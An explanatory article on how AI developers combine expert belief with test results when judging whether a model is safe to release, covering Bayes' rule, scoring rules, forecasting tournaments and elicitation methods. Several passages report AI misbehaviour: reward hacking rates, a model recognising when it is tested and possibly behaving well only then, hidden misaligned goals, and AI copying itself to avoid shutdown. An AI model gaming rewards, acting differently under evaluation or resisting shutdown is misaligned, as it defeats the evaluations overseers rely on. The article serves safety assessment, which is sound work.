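# Combining expert judgement with test results when assessing the safety of AI systems

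## What does it mean to combine expert belief with a test result?

Before a company releases a new AI system, it has to judge whether the system is safe enough. It can draw on expert belief, which is what people who know the system, or others like it, think it will do. It can also draw on evaluations, which test the system's abilities or behaviour under set conditions. Examples include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme) and red-team exercises, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The basic tool for combining belief with test results is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

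Most of the systems being assessed are large language models, and many now work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running code, browsing the web or operating other software. An agent can delete a database or leak a password, so a wrong decision to release one can do real damage.

### Why the decision needs both

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a fairly clear example of combining expert belief with test results in its Risk Report of February 2026. It assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable released model, had "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that the model would pursue consistently across many situations. The argument opens with a part on "prior expectations", which relies almost entirely on evidence other than tests of Opus 4.6. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had been widely used without warning signs. Anthropic also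 judged the training tasks too narrow to reward the pursuit of power. When its researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce one with a consistent hidden aim.

The tests consisted of simulated scenarios, inspection of the model's internal workings, monitoring of pilot use, and work by outside testers. None of them found evidence of such goals. These results are linked to the conclusion by a further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from this kind of assessment. Anthropic thought that no single one of these claims would be enough. Its August 2026 report again combines experience and testing, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

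Test results alone would leave a gap in a safety assessment because tests cover only the tasks included in them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a system that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. An evaluator can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. But users and attackers don't draw their tasks from the set, so the prediction applies to those tasks only if the set represents them well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between performance in pre-release tests and performance in the real world.

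Knowing how a system was developed helps to partly fill this gap. Anthropic conceded that its argument from earlier models works only while the new model is trained similarly to the old one and is not dramatically more capable.

Expert belief is also less reliable without good tests, as another part of the same Risk Report shows. Anthropic was assessing whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, but most of the relevant tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so well that the scores no longer separated a capable model from a dangerously capable one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The non-profit evaluator METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own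 evaluations supported that conclusion and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research.

### Who the experts are, and what a test consists of

The developer's own staff know the most about the training and have the most to gain from a release, but that incentive does not lead all of them to play down the risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that people inside both companies were alarmed by unreleased models.

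Outside researchers such as METR have less access and a smaller stake, but their independence is also limited. Anthropic held a general veto over publication of METR's review but did not use it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported questions about both the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science.

Domain specialists, such as biologists and security researchers, can recognise a dangerous answer. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has advised developers to have these specialists design tests with measurement experts. Forecasters may know little about the system, but they have a record of past predictions that anyone can check, which the other experts usually lack.

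*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest formal picture of a test. The evaluator draws tasks at random from the kind of work the system will do after release, runs the system on each one, and marks the output 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Published results are often failure rates. For instance, the safety company Gray Swan runs a public tracker of "reward hacking", where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time.

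Expert belief and test results are not fully separate. The test already depends on expert judgement, because people chose the 25 scenarios and decided what counts as cheating.

### Putting a belief into numbers

Developers mostly state their conclusions in words. Anthropic moved its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In a system card (the document that accompanies a new model) from September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model Mythos 5.1 fell short of a threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Readers can't work out from such phrases what test result would have changed the decision, as they could from probabilities.

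The same belief can be expressed as a probability, as odds or as log-odds. A probability p runs from 0 to 1. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 0.10/0.90, or about 0.111 (one to nine). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −2.20. A probability of one half has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Odds and log-odds are useful because updating a belief is multiplication on the odds scale and addition on the log-odds scale.

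Experts' probabilities are usually judged by their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about a tenth of the events they give a probability of 0.10 will occur. Checking this takes many questions with known answers, and few experts on AI safety have answered many. METR doubted that Anthropic's staff were calibrated about the effects of AI on their own work, because its earlier randomised trials with software developers had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

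A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. If one model in ten has a certain flaw, a forecaster who gives every model a 0.10 probability of having it is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help identify the flawed models.

A scoring rule penalises both failings. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a probability of 0.40 to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.16, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The same forecast gave 0.60 to the event not happening, so it scores −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives zero probability to an event that happens, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty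 is infinite.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect the best score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is smallest when p equals q. Some other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, someone who believes 0.40 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.40 but 0.40 for reporting zero, so they would do better by exaggerating.

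### Bayes' rule, worked through

In this invented example, a company has built an agent, and the claim being assessed is that it takes a seriously harmful, unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. The alternative is that it never does. If the claim is true and customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it will cause about a thousand such incidents daily.

Three experts each give a probability that the claim is true. An engineer at the company says 0.02, an outside evaluator 0.10, and an academic critic of the company 0.40. The survey of Anthropic's staff would not have distinguished these answers, because the lowest option on its most important question was "<50% chance". Each number is a prior, the probability given to a claim before considering a particular test result. The company then runs the agent on 3,000 independent test tasks and sees no failures.

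Bayes' rule in odds form says

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The posterior is the claim's probability after the test. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the test result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Many statisticians, and Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, call it the likelihood ratio.

The outside evaluator, the middle one of the three, starts with a probability of 0.10 that the claim is true, which gives prior odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. If the claim is true, the agent gets through any one task without incident with probability 0.999, and through 3,000 independent tasks with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If the agent never takes such actions, a clean result has probability 1. The Bayes factor is therefore about 0.05. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor (0.0497 before rounding) gives posterior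 odds of 0.0055, and dividing by 1.0055 converts these to a probability, also about 0.0055. The evaluator's probability that the claim is true has fallen from one in ten to about one in 180.

On the log-odds scale, the same step is −2.20 − 3.00 = −5.20. Each clean task subtracts about 0.001, so 3,000 of them subtract 3. Another 3,000 clean results on new tasks would subtract 3 more, but rerunning the same 3,000 tasks would not, because the results would mostly repeat the first set. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) explains that likelihood ratios multiply only for observations that are independent given the truth.

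| Expert | Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Outside evaluator | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| Academic critic | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.033 | 0.032 |

The test result multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the critic's odds are still about 33 times the engineer's. Their probabilities, however, are now about 3 percentage points apart, down from 38. Whether that is close enough depends on the decision. If the company will release the agent only when the probability of the claim is below 0.01, the engineer and the evaluator would now release it, but the critic would not. The critic would need about 4,200 clean tasks in total to get below 0.01, compared with about 700 for the engineer.

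The prior must not draw on the test results used to update it. If the evaluator had already seen half of the test results when she said 0.10, updating on all 3,000 results would count that half twice. Double counting is a real risk for developers' staff, who form their opinions partly by using the model and watching the tests come in.

The Bayes factor for a clean result also depends on which two claims are compared. Kaur compares a harm rate with one half as large, reasoning that safety reports most often claim a fifty per cent reduction. If the alternative in the example were a failure in 1 of every 2,000 tasks instead of no failures at all, the Bayes factor would be about 0.22, and the evaluator's probability would fall only from 0.10 to about 0.024.

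A common extension, the Beta–Binomial model, lets the true failure rate take any value from 0 to 1 instead of one of two. It represents the expert's prior as a count of imagined past successes and failures. If her prior is equivalent to one failure in 1,000 imagined tasks, she expects a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 real tasks without a failure, she expects a rate of 1 in 4,000.

A consistent reasoner would update by Bayes' rule, but people often adjust their beliefs by less than the rule requires. Psychologists call this tendency conservatism, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews it. This is one reason to ask experts for a prior and calculate the update, instead of showing them the test result and asking what they believe now.

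### What the rule leaves open

Bayes' rule takes the prior as given, so somebody has to decide whose prior to use. *CENTRY* (2026), a scheme for monitoring AI risk, starts with separate prior beliefs about a system's data, hardware and model, rather than a person's overall impression, and refines them as the system operates. Those priors still need a source. If the company wants to use all three experts, it has to merge 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40 into one number, and the common formulas give different answers.

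The Bayes factor of 0.05 also assumes that the tasks resemble real use and that the agent behaves in the test as it would outside it. There is reason to doubt the second assumption. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was under test than the previous version did. If the evaluator thinks that an agent of the harmful kind has an even chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, a clean result has a probability of about 0.52 if the claim is true. Her 0.10 then falls only to 0.055, ten times the earlier figure. Anthropic's argument needs its claim about hidden goals for this reason, because the clean assessment would count for much less without it.

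The remaining problem is that the experts may be biased. The engineer may say 0.02 because she knows the training better than anyone, or because her shares will be worth more if the agent ships. The critic may have a reputation to keep up. Whoever combines an expert's number with the test result has to decide how far to correct it without being able to tell from the number whether it reflects knowledge or bias.

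## How reliable are experts' judgements about AI safety?

Nobody can tell from a single expert's estimate whether it reflects knowledge or bias. But if many experts answer the same questions, researchers can measure how much they disagree and, once some of the answers are known, how often they were right. Most of this evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys. Its questions are mostly about the pace of AI progress or the end of humanity. Few are about whether a particular model is safe to release, so the evidence is only indirectly relevant to release decisions.

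### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters" answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of very accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, debated them in teams, then revised both. The organisers offered prize money for persuasive arguments and for accurate forecasts of nearer events. Because a prize for correctly predicting human extinction could never be paid, they rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting one another's forecasts, a technique called reciprocal scoring.

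A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI:

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion. They note that this would be odd if the participants had been reasoning by Bayes' rule, because someone who treats a well-informed opponent's forecast as evidence should move at least part of the way towards it. They explain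 this by saying that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will show whether they were right. The participants most worried about AI fit this pattern. Their forecasts were unusually extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

There are also more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread over 59 questions, and that he had met no specialist with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which quotes him, adds that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. It also notes that the two groups agreed on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, where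 both extrapolated from past data in much the same way, but disagreed about events that have never happened.

After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking) would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the specialists' 3%, so the two groups weren't mainly disagreeing about whether powerful AI will arrive.

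### Two groups, 250 times apart

In April and May 2023, the institute tested whether more serious discussion would help, using a much smaller and more intensive study. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

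Participants in the study estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% in the sceptical group. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

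The 250-fold figure compares two groups that the organisers picked because they disagreed. They took sceptics who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, and looked for concerned participants likely to say more than 10%. The eightfold gap in the tournament is a better guide to ordinary disagreement between the two kinds of expert, though its question was slightly different. People often quote the 250-fold figure as a measure of how much experts disagree, as Lohn (2026) does in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* to illustrate "astonishingly little agreement". The size of the gap also depends on the choice of average, since the initial means of the two small groups were 28.4% and 0.54%, about 53 times apart.

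Closing the gap between the groups would still take very strong evidence. Moving someone's probability from 0.001 to 0.25 takes a Bayes factor of about 333. The 3,000 clean tasks in the earlier example had a Bayes factor of 0.05, which shifts the odds twentyfold. On the log-odds scale, the gap is 5.8, nearly twice the shift from that test.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group, because each side could summarise most of the other's case. The sceptics' summary did omit the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. The two groups also largely agreed that capable AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the concerned group 88%, to AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

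The two groups differed much more over what happens next. The median concerned participant expected that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Lohn suggests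 that some of the disagreement may come from how each group treated its own ignorance, which can't be seen from a single probability.

The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the most promising. These are the group medians for three of them:

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | AI catastrophe if it happens | AI catastrophe if it doesn't |
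|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar evaluator finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |

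The METR question was among the best that anyone found, yet the organisers calculated that its answer would close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair. The question is about a test result, and the two groups would not all multiply their odds by the same Bayes factor, as everybody did in the worked example. The sceptics' odds of catastrophe are about ten times higher if the evaluator makes the finding than if it doesn't, while the concerned group's are only about 1.1 times higher. These ratios are rough, because medians taken separately for each question don't describe any one person's reasoning, but the difference between them is large. A company that asks its experts only for a prior, and then applies one agreed Bayes factor to all of them, ignores part of their disagreement.

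### What has resolved so far

By September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress on four of them. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

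| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the Olympiad result was 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the specialists. The four questions all depended on how quickly language models would improve, so one mistaken assumption could explain every failure, and it would be wrong to count them as separate.

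The specialists' advantage also disappears over the full set of questions, where they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups underestimated some technologies but were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

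Individual forecasters of both kinds were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours these formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was slightly more accurate than the no-change formula, but not more accurate than the trend formula.

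The institute now runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions roughly every month to 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. One expert's confident forecast is therefore a poor guide to the range of informed opinion. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040.

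The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in November 2025, so few of its forecasts have been scored. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) covers the panel's fourth round of questions, which asked how the growing use of AI will affect AI research and the companies that do it. The institute designed the round to draw out forecasts about whether AI will improve its own development so much that capabilities explode, as some experts believe. If the panel underestimates AI, as the tournament's participants did, it will be a poor guide to whether a model is near a dangerous threshold, because an expert who is a year behind on capabilities will tend to treat a dangerous ability as remote when it is close.

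The panel's answers have also been difficult to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its account of one question, which asked panellists to predict other people's judgements instead of giving their own. When the institute published its fifth round in February 2026, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI overtaking them at forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the dispute is about what the numbers meant, and anyone can check that against the report.

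All the AI questions that had resolved in the tournament were about progress, and there seems to be no scored record of experts forecasting whether AI systems will behave safely. The closest equivalent will come in 2030, when most of the questions from the 2023 study resolve. If an evaluator finds by then that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, the penalty on the logarithmic score will be 4.6 for the median sceptic's forecast of 1% and 1.4 for the concerned group's 25%. If no evaluator does, the penalties will be 0.01 and 0.29. On a separate question about evidence of misalignment, the median forecast was 40% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so the result will also heavily favour one side.

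### Where the errors come from

Selection into the field is the easiest bias to document. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI safety researchers, so a panel of safety researchers will be more worried than a panel of equally knowledgeable people who chose other work. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the 2023 study, the organisers found their concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and has ties to the same movement. But superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title mostly on short-range political questions, where it usually helps to assume that things will stay much as they are, but this habit made their forecasts worse on the AI benchmarks.

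Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has recently seen. The tournament's organisers showed how strong it can be by asking members of the public about the risk of human extinction in different formats. The median answer was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, depending on whether the question asked for percentages or odds and which example probabilities it included. Specialists know more, so they may be less susceptible. But the briefing material on AI risk that all participants received listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the specialists' median for extinction was 3%. The superforecasters read the same list and their median was 0.38%, so anchoring can't fully explain the specialists' estimate.

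Overconfidence is harder to establish for probabilities that nobody can check, but large shifts in experts' estimates suggest it. The lowest forecast among the sceptics in the 2023 study was one in a billion at first and one in a million eight weeks later. Whatever the reason, an estimate that can change a thousandfold in two months had little basis. The concerned group's estimates could also be unstable. Asked to imagine a series of AI disasters with rising death tolls, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 37% when they had about ten minutes per question. On a more carefully worded version, with about an hour to think, they said 17%. The first answer is above their usual estimate and the second is below it, so imagining the same kind of event raised their estimate in one case and lowered it in the other. The change of wording may explain some of the difference, but that is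 still a problem because a company surveying its own staff could easily use either wording.

When experts share information, a panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Lohn points out that if two experts read the same articles and reach different conclusions, their assessments are not independent evidence. The cruxes suggest that people also rely on their own circle. A change of mind by respected alignment researchers was among the events that would most move the concerned group, as was a change of mind by superforecasters for the sceptics. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something new, but it also means that one influential person's error can affect many forecasts.

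A standard formula gives an idea of the cost. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is about as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Take the 16 staff in Anthropic's survey, and suppose that ρ is 0.5. Nobody has measured the real value, but these are colleagues who use the same model for similar work. The 16 would then be worth 16/8.5, or about 1.9 independent people. With the same ρ, a thousand such experts would be worth just under two. The tournament results show both sides of this: taking the median removed the errors that were peculiar to individuals, but it couldn't remove the low expectations of AI that most participants shared.

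The evidence on employment and reputation is thinner and mostly indirect. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. The executives may know something the panel doesn't, but they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress. On reputation, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued that safety researchers have more to lose from changing their minds than superforecasters do. The commenter reasoned that the researchers are among the most important people in history if the danger is real, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by going from 0.1% to 2%. This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure anyone's bias, so an assessor can't use it to decide how much to lower a particular person's estimate,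 or whether to lower it at all.

### Does short-run accuracy carry over to rare catastrophes?

Knowing who was right about AI in 2025 gives little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others.

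A good record may still deserve some weight because some forecasting habits are general, such as looking up how often similar things have happened and avoiding extreme probabilities. There is a little evidence that skill extends to long-range forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led much of the research on superforecasters, in which experts beat simple base rates on some questions even 25 years ahead, though they did much worse than on two-year forecasts. The near-zero correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. They are based on only 38 questions, several of them about things like the price of hydrogen, and a set that small could easily fail to show a modest relationship.

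However, nobody gets practice at forecasting extinction. In the competition that made superforecasters famous, questions were open for 214 days on average, after which forecasters learned whether they had been right. They would learn almost nothing from humanity surviving to 2100. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance expects survival with probability 0.97, and someone who gives it a 0.38% chance expects survival with probability 0.9962. The Bayes factor between the two forecasts is 0.974, so survival would barely distinguish them. Knowing about AI progress may not help much either, as the 2023 groups agreed that very capable AI was coming but disagreed 250-fold about the consequences.

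For extinction, the second argument seems stronger, and a good record on benchmarks should count for little. But many release decisions involve less extreme harms. If the agent in the earlier example is the harmful kind, it will cause about a thousand incidents on its first day. If somebody detects and reports them, the company could score the engineer's estimate of 0.02 and the critic's estimate of 0.40 within a week of release. After twenty or thirty releases, it would know something about whose judgement to trust on that kind of harm.

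## How can experts' beliefs be drawn out truthfully and weighted?

Waiting for twenty or thirty releases is a slow way to learn whose judgement to trust. Researchers in fields such as nuclear safety and climate science have long had to rely on experts when data are scarce, and they have developed procedures for doing so, called structured expert elicitation. Some of these procedures change how an analyst questions experts, to reduce bias in their answers. Others use questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give each expert.

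### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree and the reasons behind outlying estimates. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle.

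The private first round stops people from anchoring on whoever speaks first. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to contradict her head of department. But over repeated rounds, estimates can also converge because people drift towards the middle without learning anything. Three rounds typically take three to four months, so the method is of little use to a company that has to decide on a release in weeks.

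The IDEA protocol is a newer variant with two rounds and no attempt to reach consensus. Its name stands for its four steps:

| Step | What happens | What it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Experts look for evidence and privately give a low, a high and a best estimate, with their confidence in the range | Anchoring on other people; overconfidence |
| Discuss | The group sees its anonymous estimates and compares reasons and evidence | Misread questions; attention only to confirming evidence |
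| Estimate | Experts privately give a second set of estimates | Pressure to agree |
| Aggregate | The analyst averages the second estimates | Individual errors; the influence of dominant people |

In another protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group discusses its differences until it reaches a consensus, according to *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA, explains that the protocol avoids seeking consensus so that peer pressure doesn't distort individual judgements.

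Experts choose their own confidence level in the first step because earlier research found that this makes them less overconfident. Suppose an expert's best estimate is that an agent will fail 10 of 1,000 tasks, and she is 50% confident that the number will be between 5 and 20. To make the experts' ranges comparable, the analyst converts each one to 80% confidence. For this expert, the analyst multiplies the distance from her best estimate to each end of the range by 80/50, which gives a range of 2 to 26. She can change it in the second round if she thinks it is too wide.

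In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried the protocol on 76 people and 14 questions about the near future of the Great Barrier Reef. The answers to 13 of the questions later became known. They divided the participants at random into eight groups. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. Some of the largest gains came from clearing up mistakes. On a question about the density of coral-eating starfish, one participant corrected an estimate of 60 to 0.6 during the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14.

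The study had no control group, so the participants might have improved just as much by reviewing their answers alone. They also anchored on their initial answers, as the median participant changed only three of their 13 best estimates.

Its findings on whom to ask seem more useful for AI companies. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate people were not the ones their peers had recommended. Peers recommended more than twice as many men as women, but the typical woman's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the typical man. Averaging all 58 people's answers worked no better than averaging those of a typical group of five to nine, as one would expect if people shared many of the same errors.

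Other evidence comes from people who use or develop the protocol. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* mentions early studies in which it did well compared with prediction markets, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports accurate predictions of which research findings would replicate. The protocol probably helps with ambiguous questions and careless mistakes. It is less likely to change deeply held views, since four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly changed anyone's mind.

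### Cooke's classical model

If reputation doesn't show who is accurate, an analyst can test the experts. Roger Cooke set out the best-known method for this, the classical model, in 1991. The experts answer the questions of interest and also a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, they give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

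These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find the truth in each bin about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for how far an expert departs from this:

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

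where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

The information score I is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers all the experts' answers and the truth, with a margin of 10% on each side. If rₖ is the share of this range that bin k takes up, the score is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off.

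Suppose the engineer, the outside evaluator and the academic critic from the earlier example answer 20 seed questions about failure rates in older models. For simplicity, each expert's range covers a fixed share of the background range on every question, with the median in the middle.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | C | Share of range covered | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
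| Engineer | 3, 7, 6, 4 | 0.026 | 10% | 1.76 | 0.045 | 5% |
| Outside evaluator | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 30% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 89% |
| Academic critic | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 60% | 0.23 | 0.054 | 6% |

For the engineer, T is 2 × (3 ln 3 + 7 ln(7/9) + 6 ln(6/9) + 4 ln 4), or 9.3. Her ranges were a sixth as wide as the critic's, but the true value fell outside them seven times when about two misses were expected, so she and the critic get similar weights. These weights give an average of 0.11 for the experts' earlier probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, compared with 0.17 if the experts were weighted equally.

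The most quoted evidence for performance weighting is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a review by Cooke and Goossens in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the reviewers scored both methods on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights, and with the same measure, the product of calibration and information. A fairer comparison sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the results on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 26 of them. This was because they gave much narrower ranges, however, and on average they were less well calibrated than equal weights. That trade-off is a bad one for a safety assessment if the danger lies in the part of the range that has been cut off.

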